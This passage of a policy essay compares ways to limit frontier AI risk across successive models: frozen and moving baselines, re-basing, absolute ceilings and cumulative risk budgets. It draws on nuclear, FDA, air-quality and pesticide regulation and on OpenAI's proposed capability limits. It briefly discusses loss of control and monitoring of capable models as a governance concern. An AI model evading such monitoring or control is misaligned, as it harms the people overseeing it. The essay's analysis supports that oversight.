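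- its performance on automated tests in risky domains had improved as much as if its developers had scaled up training compute at least fourfold;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of a model had accumulated.

If neither applied, Anthropic required no further testing, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order it.

Suppose Anthropic released three models in a row, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. If Anthropic compared each model only with its predecessor, none would come near the fourfold trigger. But the three models would have 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so comparing them with that model would trigger a new assessment at the third.

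Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it could not measure the effect of these techniques more precisely. The limit was originally three months, but the company raised it to six in October 2024 after finding that staff were running frequent evaluations at the expense of better ones. Anthropic estimated that computing power for frontier training had grown 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. At those rates, effective compute quadruples in six to seven months, so the two triggers would have come at similar intervals.

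This method guarantees reassessment, but it doesn't limit the total increase in risk. After each full assessment, the newly assessed model becomes the reference and counting restarts. Anthropic's policy had some protection against a ratchet because the full assessment compared the model with fixed thresholds, including the one tied to 2023. If the full assessment also used a moving baseline, a developer could examine every model thoroughly and still approve steadily rising risk.

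OpenAI's rule on repeat testing is less exact. OpenAI tests incremental updates if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but does not specify which model it measures the increase against. So a long series of unsurprising updates might never meet the condition.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for medical devices. Manufacturers often modify a device after the FDA has cleared it for sale, and they have to work out whether a change requires a new clearance. Under FDA guidance, they should compare the modified device with the last version the agency cleared rather than the last version they sold, so ten small changes to an infusion pump count together. A device can still drift far from its original version over many clearances, because each one moves the reference forward. But the reference moves only after an outside regulator has examined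 the device, whereas under Anthropic's policy the company carried out the assessment and then reset the reference itself.

### When the world changes for other reasons

The Frontier Model Forum complains that static standards don't account for changes in threats, some of which have nothing to do with AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment and newly published scientific methods. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 4% could do it today without AI, and 5% could do it with a new model. A test against the 2021 baseline would show an increase of three percentage points, although AI is responsible for only one of them.

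The obvious remedy is to compare each model with the present world minus AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. OpenAI's "net new" criterion can be read the same way. The baseline would then rise as equipment gets cheaper, but not with each new model. This seems better in principle than fixing a date, but it will become harder to apply as AI spreads. Once attackers have routinely used language models for several years, the only records of attacks without them will be old, so in practice the baseline will again be fixed at a past date. Analysts will also struggle to decide what counts as a world without AI if AI helped design the cheaper equipment.

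Improved defences create the opposite problem. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more carefully, a model that helps novices design a pathogen may cause fewer attacks than it would have in 2021. The developer can include the new defences in its estimate of today's risk and compare that estimate with the old level, so they are not a good reason to move the baseline. In the ten-model example, defences that cut the risk by a tenth would bring the second successor from 0.121% to 0.109%, and it would pass. Because a fixed limit on risk can give full credit for defences, it also gives developers a reason to pay for them.

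The existing clauses instead measure what a model enables people to do, not how likely an attack is. This approach is easier to defend for some harms than for others. In version 2.2, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" against weapons made by novices. It was less sure about cyberattacks, since it thought similar capabilities might also help defenders, and it set no fixed threshold for them. Later events support the distinction. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. A test based on the software of 2021 would give a model credit for exploiting flaws that no longer exist.

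### The choice of date

Companies have used 2021, 2023 and 2024 as baseline years, and none is uniquely correct. The choice still matters because a frozen baseline allows whatever risk existed on that date. If the developer in the ten-model example froze the baseline at the fifth successor instead of the starting model, a 10% allowance would permit a yearly risk of 0.177% instead of 0.110%. But either date would control later growth, which weakens the objection that the date is arbitrary.

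A sensible baseline date is one before AI had added much to the harm in question. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If that was right, and other companies' models were no more dangerous, baselines of 2021 and 2023 should give similar results for severe biological risks. A baseline of late 2026 would be very different because it would include models that their own developers regard as dangerous.

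An early baseline date has a stronger effect for loss of control. The risk from a rogue frontier model was presumably close to zero in 2021, so all the risk from a later model counts as marginal. Measuring marginal risk against 2021 therefore gives the same figure as estimating absolute risk, and is just as difficult.

### If competitors move on

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a static standard could "handicap development" if other companies proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. The size of the handicap depends on how the developer uses the baseline. If it only publishes how each model compares with the 2021 baseline, it has to do some extra testing. If the comparison triggers safeguards, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses, it must also implement them. It faces the full handicap only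 if it refuses to release any model above a fixed limit while its competitors release theirs.

A developer worried about competition could therefore keep the frozen baseline in its reports and argue separately that it should be allowed to go ahead. It might say that its model is 60% riskier than the baseline but adds very little to the risk from a competitor's released model. Readers could then judge the excuse knowing the total increase in risk. This would not limit the risk, but it would address Alaga and Chen's main complaint at little commercial cost.

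The Forum suggests a different compromise, in which developers promise safety standards as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to allow the comparison. This would prevent a company from falling behind the general standard, but if that standard declined, the promise would require less of everyone.

OpenAI has proposed common rules instead, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Leading developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies are not at a commercial disadvantage. Such a rule would remove most of that disadvantage without moving the baseline, but only if the other developers accepted it.

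### Re-basing on a published schedule

No baseline is likely to remain useful forever. A comparison with 2021 may mean little in 2040, when much of the equipment, software and expertise of 2021 will have disappeared. Developers could re-base by replacing the old reference date with a newer one. RBC-Ukraine describes OpenAI's proposal in similar terms. The proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would review the limits regularly as safety methods, cyberdefences and human capabilities improve.

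Re-basing brings back some of the ratchet, and how much depends on how often it happens. The next table applies a 10% allowance to the ten-model example. It assumes developers use the whole allowance and then accept the level they have reached as the new baseline.

| Releases between re-basings | Highest yearly risk of the tenth successor | Rise over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a moving baseline) | 0.259% | 159% |
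| 2 | 0.161% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.121% | 21% |
| No re-basing | 0.110% | 10% |

If the baseline is reset on a calendar schedule, developers can no longer raise the limit by releasing models more often. With one reset a year and a 10% allowance, the permitted risk would take more than seven years to double, however many models the industry released. The limit would still ratchet up, though more slowly than under a moving baseline.

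Developers could avoid most of the remaining growth if, at each re-basing, they updated the baseline for cheaper equipment, new scientific publications and other changes unrelated to AI, but still counted the risk that AI had added since the original date. They could also publish figures on both the old and the new basis for the first model after the change. Similarly, when statistical offices give a price index a new base year, they link the old series to the new one so that people can still calculate how much prices have risen over the whole period.

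Setting the schedule in advance also matters. In March 2025 Anthropic adopted a general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. It makes sense to review a threshold after learning what it takes to meet it, but the company would then be reviewing its thresholds just as its models were reaching them, when it has the most to gain from looser ones. A date set years ahead keeps the company from choosing that moment, and a published calculation makes it harder to hide a relaxation among technical updates.

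Even when the re-basing is honest, comparing the new risk level with the old one does not show whether the new level is acceptable. If the risk has risen by 10% since the last date, someone has to decide whether to accept that rise or have developers bring the risk back down before the count starts again.

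## The case for an absolute ceiling over a relative test

An absolute ceiling sets in advance how much risk is acceptable. Each new model must add only a little risk, as under any relative test, and must also keep the total within the limit. In the ten-model example, with a ceiling of 0.2% a year, the seventh successor passes at 0.195% and the eighth fails at 0.214%. The developer can still release the eighth if better safeguards bring its risk down to 0.2%.

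A frozen baseline also sets a limit, but that limit depends on the starting model's risk. If the starting model had carried a 1% yearly risk, a 10% allowance would permit 1.1%, whereas a ceiling of 0.2% would have ruled out the starting model too. However, a ceiling requires the developer to estimate the total risk.

A ceiling could also work without a relative test, but then the developer could raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% in a single release. If the new model were twice as risky as the developer thought, the risk would reach 0.4% before anyone noticed. Small steps give people more chances to find such an error while the total is still well below the limit.

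### How the US nuclear regulator combines the two tests

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors in the United States, uses a rule of this kind, set out in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which it first issued in July 1998. The figures below come from the guide's third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

The guide covers changes that operators want to make to plants the NRC has already licensed. For example, an operator might want to test some valves less often, which saves money but may make an accident slightly more likely. An operator can ask for many such changes over a plant's life, so the NRC faces much the same problem as someone approving a long series of AI models.

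The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Engineers calculate it by listing the sequences of failures that could lead to such an accident and adding up their frequencies. A second measure, large early release frequency, counts only accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The table gives the limits per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

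| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the NRC will consider without a calculated total | Below 1 | Below 0.1 |
| Increase it will consider only if the total is low enough | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Limit on the total in that case | 100 | 10 |
| Increase it would not normally consider | Above 10 | Above 1 |

The permitted increase therefore depends on how risky the plant already is. An operator that can reasonably show a core damage frequency below 100 per million may ask for an increase of up to 10 per million, while one that cannot show this has to stay below 1 per million. Even for these smallest increases, if there are signs that a plant's total is considerably above 100 per million, the NRC wants the operator to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it.

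The NRC derived these limits from safety goals it adopted in 1986, which aim to keep the risk from nuclear plants to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. Core damage frequency stands in for the risk of dying from cancer caused by radiation, and large early release frequency for the risk of dying soon after an accident. The NRC could have allowed larger increases as long as the public remained adequately protected. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

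### One application, and then nineteen more

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 40 per million reactor-years and a large early release frequency of 3. (This plant and the others below are invented.) Its operator wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs. Its engineers calculate that this would add 3 per million to the core damage frequency and 0.2 per million to the large early release frequency.

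Both increases fall in the middle band, so the operator has to show that the totals are low enough. Because the totals would be 43 and 3.2, well below the limits of 100 and 10, the NRC will consider the request. It still has to decide whether the change complies with its regulations, preserves several layers of protection, and leaves sufficient safety margins. The operator also has to monitor the effects afterwards.

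A plant with a core damage frequency of 300 could not make the same change, even though it would raise the frequency by the same amount. It could ask for an increase of 0.5, but the NRC might ask why the operator was not reducing the risk.

If the operator of the original plant kept making requests that each added 3 per million, the core damage frequency would reach 97 per million after nineteen requests. The twentieth would bring it to 100, and the NRC would not consider that request under these guidelines.

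The operator might try to avoid the limit by dividing an increase of 3 into four increases of 0.75, each small enough for the lowest band. The NRC counters this by asking operators to keep track of earlier changes. Ideally, the operator's risk model already includes them. If not, the operator should report the calculated effect of each change it has submitted to the NRC but not yet added to the model. When one application contains several changes, the bands apply to their combined effect. As a plant approaches the limits, the operator should also report the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's total risk.

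The NRC believes this record helps show that an operator's risk assessment is "not just used to systematically increase risk". However, operators may use a different method if they can justify it, and the guide sets no numerical limit on the sum of many small increases. Reviewers can therefore see a gradual rise by tracking it, but they still have to decide when to stop it.

The NRC also describes the lines between its bands as "intentionally blurry". Because risk calculations are approximate, the NRC may accept a change slightly over a line or ask harder questions about one slightly under it. Operators that approve their own changes under an authorised process do not have this discretion. If their figures exceed the guidelines, they cannot treat the guidelines as met, though they can take their case to the NRC. This stricter rule is more relevant to frontier AI because developers mostly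 approve their own models.

The nuclear limits may change. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations under a presidential order. The NRC's reactor safety advisory committee (ACRS) lists alternative risk-informed acceptance criteria among the proposal's main topics.

### Fifty years below the ceiling

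A ceiling on yearly risk does not limit the risk over a longer period. A constant risk of 0.1% a year stays below a ceiling of 0.2%, but over fifty years it gives a 4.9% chance of at least one catastrophe. At the ceiling, the chance is 9.5%. Someone might accept a 0.1% risk for next year but refuse a 4.9% risk over fifty years if asked about it directly.

A ceiling on each source of risk has a similar gap. Suppose a country has a hundred reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 100 per million reactor-years. In fifty years, they accumulate 5,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one core damage accident in that time is about 39%. The chance of at least one large early release, at the limit of 10 per million reactor-years, is about 4.9%. The NRC's bands apply to one plant at a time, so they do not stop the combined risk from growing as companies build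 more plants.

Anyone who proposes a ceiling for AI has to specify whether it covers each model or all models together. If each model were limited to a yearly risk of 0.2%, ten independent models could together carry a risk of almost 2%. A limit on the combined risk from all models would control the total, but no developer could guarantee on its own that the limit would be met.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

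The closest equivalent to a ceiling in AI is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a stated harm may become. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have any clear risk thresholds, although other industries have long used them. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

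The main argument for risk thresholds is that they deal directly with what society cares about, which is how likely people are to suffer serious harm. A capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or miss one that is dangerous. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. Without them, a company could unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place.

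Setting the threshold in advance also prevents a company from adjusting its standard to fit the risk a new model turns out to pose. A company that has spent heavily on the model has a strong incentive to decide that this risk is acceptable, whatever it is. A commitment to keep absolute risk "acceptable", like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, protects against this only if someone defines "acceptable" in advance.

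However, Koessler and colleagues concede that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Setting the limit also means deciding how much harm to accept in return for AI's benefits, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that decision. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

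Suppose, for illustration, that twenty groups a year try to make a certain biological weapon, and a regulator wants the yearly chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 0.2%. Each group's chance of success must then be below about 0.01%. The company works out which abilities a model would need to raise a typical group's chance to that level, and those abilities become the capability threshold. A model below the threshold needs no special safeguards.

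The company can do the same calculation for a model with safeguards. If the filters keep eighteen of the twenty groups from getting any help, and groups without help have almost no chance, the other two groups could each have a 0.1% chance without exceeding the limit. So the company could release a model that raises a group's chance ten times as much, as long as the filters work that well.

Used this way, a capability threshold stands in for a ceiling on risk, much as core damage frequency stands in for cancer deaths. But the NRC derived its limits from an acceptable level of harm, whereas AI companies, Koessler and colleagues observed, mostly asked whether a capability could possibly cause a catastrophe, without considering how likely that was. A threshold set that way might be far too strict or far too lenient, and nobody could tell which without estimating the risk.

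A risk threshold works as a ceiling only if it applies to the total risk. One of the sample thresholds in the paper would prevent the likelihood of a costly cyberattack from rising by more than a certain number of percentage points. If a company applied that limit to each model separately, with a moving baseline, the total could still rise with each new model.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

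OpenAI proposed common rules on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They call for proof of safeguards at each capability threshold and for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Altman and Brockman justify these limits by arguing that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

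OpenAI gives no figure for any of these limits. The Greek news site Infocom points out that the proposal also doesn't say how anyone would enforce them or what part governments would play. It does suggest using a measure called perplexity alongside other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

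Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

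In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives approximate scores for several of the company's models. The third column of the table converts each score into the constant probability that would produce it, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
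| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will pass until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He hopes developers will then agree on further limits in the same way.

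A limit based on perplexity would have some advantages over a limit on computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of progress. He quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently. If a developer learned to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model would fall further below a computing limit, but its perplexity score would stay the same.

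### Why a limit on capability does not limit risk

In the example with twenty groups, the capability threshold depends on how many groups try to make the weapon. If forty groups tried instead, the yearly risk would double to about 0.4%. If someone stole the safeguarded model and gave every group an unfiltered copy, each of the twenty would have a 0.1% chance of success, and the risk would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. Better screening of DNA orders could also reduce the risk. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result in all these cases.

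Perplexity is an even less direct measure of risk because it measures capability imperfectly. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their perplexity. A developer that had reached the agreed limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by training them to reason, without exceeding the limit. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, which would have to detect these gains.

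It would also be hard to choose the number. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would therefore not correspond to any known level of risk. He adds that no model can score 0, because all text is somewhat unpredictable, but nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger increases in intelligence, so a small error in setting the limit will matter more.

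Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because each developer trains and tests on different text and OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code. Infocom, citing the technology news site TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify those scores. Pachocki believes that developers can find a way to compare their models if they commit to transparency.

A limit on capability makes more sense for loss of control than for misuse. If the danger is that people can no longer understand or monitor a system, the risk depends directly on how far the system's abilities exceed theirs, not on how many terrorists there are. But it would also depend on how many systems were running and what they had access to.

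### What a rising ceiling gives up

In a statement that RBC-Ukraine reproduces, Altman wrote that OpenAI's limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities ...". Such increases make sense for a limit on capability. In the weapons example, better filters let the company raise that limit and release a more capable model without raising the ceiling on risk, and the yearly risk stayed below 0.2%.

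OpenAI's proposal sets no fixed risk ceiling to check such increases against. Growing confidence in safety measures is a weaker condition than evidence that risk is still below a stated figure, since people can become more confident simply because nothing has gone wrong yet. Requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards would help, but someone would still have to decide how much risk "sufficient" safeguards may leave.

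A ceiling on risk may not stop any model if the ceiling rises too. If the ceiling in the ten-model example rose by 5% with every release, it would first block the fifteenth successor instead of the eighth, and by then the ceiling would have passed 0.4%. If it rose by 10%, as fast as the risk, it would never block a model, and the risk would grow exactly as it does under a relative test alone.

A limit tied to human abilities could also become a moving baseline. OpenAI does not specify whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with the help of AI. If they do, each new model makes people more capable, which raises the limit for the next model. Developers could avoid this by comparing models with people working without AI.

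### If developers use all the room below the limit

A common objection to fixed limits is that companies treat them as targets. In the ten-model example, the developer nearly doubles the yearly risk before the ceiling stops it. If the developer could easily have kept the risk at 0.1%, the ceiling allows an avoidable increase. The relative test slows the increase but does not prevent it.

Many industries address this problem with a duty to keep reducing risk below the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues describe its usual form, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. ALARP applies between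 such limits.

Suppose an AI developer could reduce the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.15% to 0.12%, and a regulator values the harm at $10 billion. The reduction is worth $3 million a year. Under ALARP, the developer would probably have to adopt a safeguard that cost $5 million a year, because its cost would not be grossly higher than the benefit. It could refuse one that cost $300 million. With only a ceiling of 0.2%, it could refuse both.

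Critics of ALARP consider it vague and say it causes excessive caution and holds back innovation. ALARP also requires an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk. The NRC takes a less exact approach and asks operators to describe the benefits of any increase in risk and show that they are proportionate to it. An AI developer could do this even without a reliable estimate, and would at least have to justify increases in risk that stay below the ceiling.

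### If nobody can measure the total

The more serious objection is that a ceiling has no effect if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a developer estimates that the yearly risk is somewhere between 0.02% and 2%. A ceiling of 0.2% falls within that range, so the developer can defend a release with optimistic assumptions and a critic can oppose it with pessimistic ones.

Part of the answer is to assign the burden of proof. The NRC puts it on the operator, which has to show that total risk is low enough before it can make a moderate increase. An operator that cannot show this may make only very small increases, which gives it a reason to pay for better estimates.

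The result also depends on which figure the developer compares with the ceiling. The NRC compares its limits with the mean of the possible values, which gives weight to the worst possibilities. If the developer is 90% sure that the risk lies between 0.02% and 2%, with a median of 0.2%, the mean is about 0.53%. This assumes a lognormal distribution, a common choice when an estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The model would fail, and the developer could lower the mean either by reducing the risk or by showing that the worst cases are less likely than it had thought.

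These rules would be much harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but even their risk estimates are incomplete. The NRC acknowledges that it cannot yet explicitly assess how a company's organisational performance affects its plant's risk. AI developers have far less evidence, and a regulator that demanded proof of a low total might not be able to approve any significant advance. The rule would then ban new frontier models for as long as the estimates stayed poor, though some people would consider that right given what is at stake.

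Koessler and colleagues avoid this outcome by letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, but a company can then exceed the threshold and point to other considerations. A middle course would be to copy the NRC's treatment of operators that approve their own changes. A developer whose estimate was above the ceiling could then proceed only with the agreement of an outside body, which would need the power to refuse.

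A rough estimate is enough to fail a model whose risk is far above the ceiling. If a developer's own estimate ran from 1% to 20% a year, the whole range would lie above a ceiling of 0.2%.

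## The case for a cumulative risk budget

A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk over many years, which a yearly ceiling leaves open. Someone sets the amount of risk allowed for a stated harm and period, such as a 1% chance of a particular catastrophe over ten years, and each approval uses up part of that amount until none is left.

### The formula and what it guarantees

Call the budget *B*. The first approved model draws *p*₁ from it, the second draws *p*₂, and so on. Developers may keep approving models as long as

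*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ *B*

Each *p* is the probability that the harm happens through that model within the period. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if the draws add up to no more than *B*, the probability that any of the models causes the harm is at most *B*.

Unlike the formula for independent exposures, adding up the models' risks gives an upper limit on the total risk however their failures are related. Suppose ten models each have a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, so together they count as 1% against the budget. If they fail independently, the true total is 0.996%. If they all share one hidden flaw and can only fail together, it is 0.1%. The true total can never exceed 1%. The disadvantage is that developers whose models share flaws will run out of budget sooner than the true risk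 requires.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If every estimated draw is a fifth of the true risk, a 1% budget permits a risk of up to 5%. The draws also have to cover every route to the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that companies may have to start with a few key scenarios, because comprehensive risk models are extremely difficult to build. A budget based on those scenarios would leave out the risk from all the others. If an attacker needs two models to cause the harm, one model's draw has to include that risk, most sensibly the later model's, since its release makes the combination possible.

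Each developer should also draw the risk it adds when it joins the race, so that the draws add up to the total risk. In the earlier example of three developers racing to build a dangerous system, the total risk is 89.3%, but the account would show less than 9 percentage points of it if each developer drew only the amount by which the risk would fall if it withdrew.

A budget can therefore work with comparisons against the present world, as long as someone records the risk each model adds and keeps it in the running total. These additions have to be in percentage points of probability, since nobody can add up statements like "10% riskier than the last model".

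### A 1% budget in the ten-model example

Suppose the developer in the ten-model example has a budget of 1%, starting with the first successor, and uses each model for one year.

| Year | Model in use | Draw | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st successor | 0.110% | 0.110% |
| 3 | 3rd successor | 0.133% | 0.364% |
| 5 | 5th successor | 0.161% | 0.672% |
| 6 | 6th successor | 0.177% | 0.849% |
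| 7 | 7th successor | 0.195% | 1.044% |

The developer exceeds its risk budget in the seventh year. To stay within the budget, it could use the seventh successor for about nine months, or for the whole year if better safeguards reduced the model's risk to 0.151%.

Under a ceiling of 0.2% a year, the developer could have used the seventh successor indefinitely. But a budget eventually runs out even if the risk never rises. A steady 0.1% a year uses up a 1% budget in ten years. To continue for longer, the developer has to keep reducing the risk. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and each new model is 10% less risky than the one before, the total never exceeds 1%.

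The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, reasons similarly about the whole human future. His interviewer on the podcast Clearer Thinking suggested that humanity might accept a 1% risk for one year but would then have to reduce it, and Ord agreed. A constant 1% risk each year would give a 63% chance of disaster within a century.

Ord compares the present with the long period in which humanity faced only natural threats, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, he argues that the extinction risk from those threats must be below 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of them. His best guess is 1 in 10,000, which would let a species last a million years on average. This is a good reason to limit the sum of risks over time, but it doesn't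 determine what share of the total AI developers may use.

### Differential privacy

The most precise budget in use comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most ε if altering one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε.

For example, suppose a researcher asks people whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person secretly spins a wheel and, depending on the result, either answers truthfully (with 75% probability) or gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who has used the drug (75%) as from someone who hasn't (25%), so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the researcher asks again and everyone spins again, two "yes" answers are nine times as likely from a user as from a non-user. The factors multiply,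 so the values of ε add up to about 2.2.

Under the basic composition theorem of differential privacy, if several analyses have privacy losses of ε₁, ε₂ and so on, their combined loss is at most the sum. The data holder can therefore set a total in advance and stop answering questions when the sum reaches it. The theorem holds even if the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A cumulative risk budget for AI models has the same property, provided the risk counted for each model reflects everything known when the developer approves it. This matters because developers plan each new model in light of what the last one did.

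Data holders can calculate privacy loss because they add the randomness themselves and know exactly how much they added. The resulting limit holds whatever an attacker tries. The union bound lets AI developers add up their risks just as rigorously, but they have no comparable way to calculate each risk, because nobody can work out from a model's design how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe.

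### Increments under the US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act sets a pollution budget for places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Without it, companies could keep building factories in a clean area until its air was as dirty as the national limit allows. The rules, in the U.S. Code's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration of Air Quality*, combine a baseline, a maximum increase over it called an increment, and an overall ceiling.

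The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the increments for fine particles, or soot, in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010). The annual average may rise by 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most clean areas, but by only 1 in large national parks and wilderness areas. The ceiling is now 9 micrograms, down from 12. AP (2026) reports that a federal appeals court kept the new ceiling in place in June, rejecting the EPA's own request to abandon it.

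An area's baseline is the level of a pollutant there when the first company applied for a permit to build a major new source of it. Later applicants draw on the same increment. Under the U.S. Code, each applicant must show that its emissions will not push the area past the increment or the national standard.

Suppose an area starts at 4 micrograms and is allowed an increment of 4 more. Three factories that add 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 micrograms use up 3.7 of that increment. A fourth that would add 0.5 can't get a permit, even though the total would be 8.2, which is below the national ceiling of 9. In another area that starts at 7, pollution can rise by only 2 micrograms before it reaches the ceiling, so half the increment goes unused.

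This budget can be counted because engineers can express every factory's effect in the same unit and check the total with instruments. However, Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, a legal study of the programme's first thirty years, found that the EPA mostly chose to track increments with computer models of emissions instead of measuring the air. Officials rarely wrote down an area's baseline, and never its local ceiling. The baseline dates depended on when somebody happened to apply, a process that Stensvaag (2005) describes as random and chaotic.

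One of the EPA's reasons was that instruments can't separate pollution that counts against the increment from pollution that doesn't. State governors may exempt some sources, including temporary construction work and new factories abroad. Stensvaag gives an example with coarser particles, which had an increment of 17 micrograms. If an area's level rises from 20 to 30, the area appears to have used 10. But if 6 of those 10 are exempt, it has used only 4, and the level can reach 43 micrograms instead of 37 before the increment runs out. An AI budget that left out foreign models would likewise allow total risk to exceed the intended limit.

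Companies could also gain room to pollute by recalculating how much of the increment existing plants had used. In one case, the EPA had estimated a plant's use with a deliberately pessimistic model, and it said later applicants could redo the estimate with a less pessimistic one. Stensvaag concludes that the agency ran the programme to maximise industrial growth. He would require each new applicant to account for measured pollution levels instead of modelled estimates.

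Small draws can also add up to the whole budget. Under the EPA's 2010 rule, a project could skip the full analysis of its combined effect with other sources if its own contribution was below a limit, which in most areas was an annual average of 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter. Fourteen projects that each added 0.29 could have used up the whole increment without that analysis. A federal appeals court vacated this exemption in 2013. An AI budget would need to avoid a similar rule that counts a model as drawing nothing if it adds little enough risk.

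### The pesticide risk cup

The EPA has a different budget for pesticides. Since 1996, Congress has required it to consider aggregate exposure. *General Principles for Performing Aggregate Exposure and Risk Assessments for Pesticides* defines this as exposure to a single chemical from every relevant source, including food, drinking water and use around the home. Washington State University explains the idea as a "risk cup". The brim is the reference dose, roughly the amount a person can take in every day for a lifetime without expected harm. When the combined exposure reaches the brim, the EPA allows no further uses.

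Suppose a pesticide's reference dose is 0.010 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and people already take in 0.008. The manufacturer wants to sell it for use on a new crop, which would add 0.003. The total would be 0.011, so the EPA would have to refuse, even though the new use by itself is well below the limit. The manufacturer could make room by giving up an older use.

The law also requires the EPA to consider the cumulative effects of different pesticides that are toxic in the same way (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998, *The Food Quality Protection Act*). A company therefore can't count on getting a new risk allowance just by selling a slightly different chemical. The equivalent for AI would be a single risk budget for all models that could cause the same harm in the same way, whoever made them.

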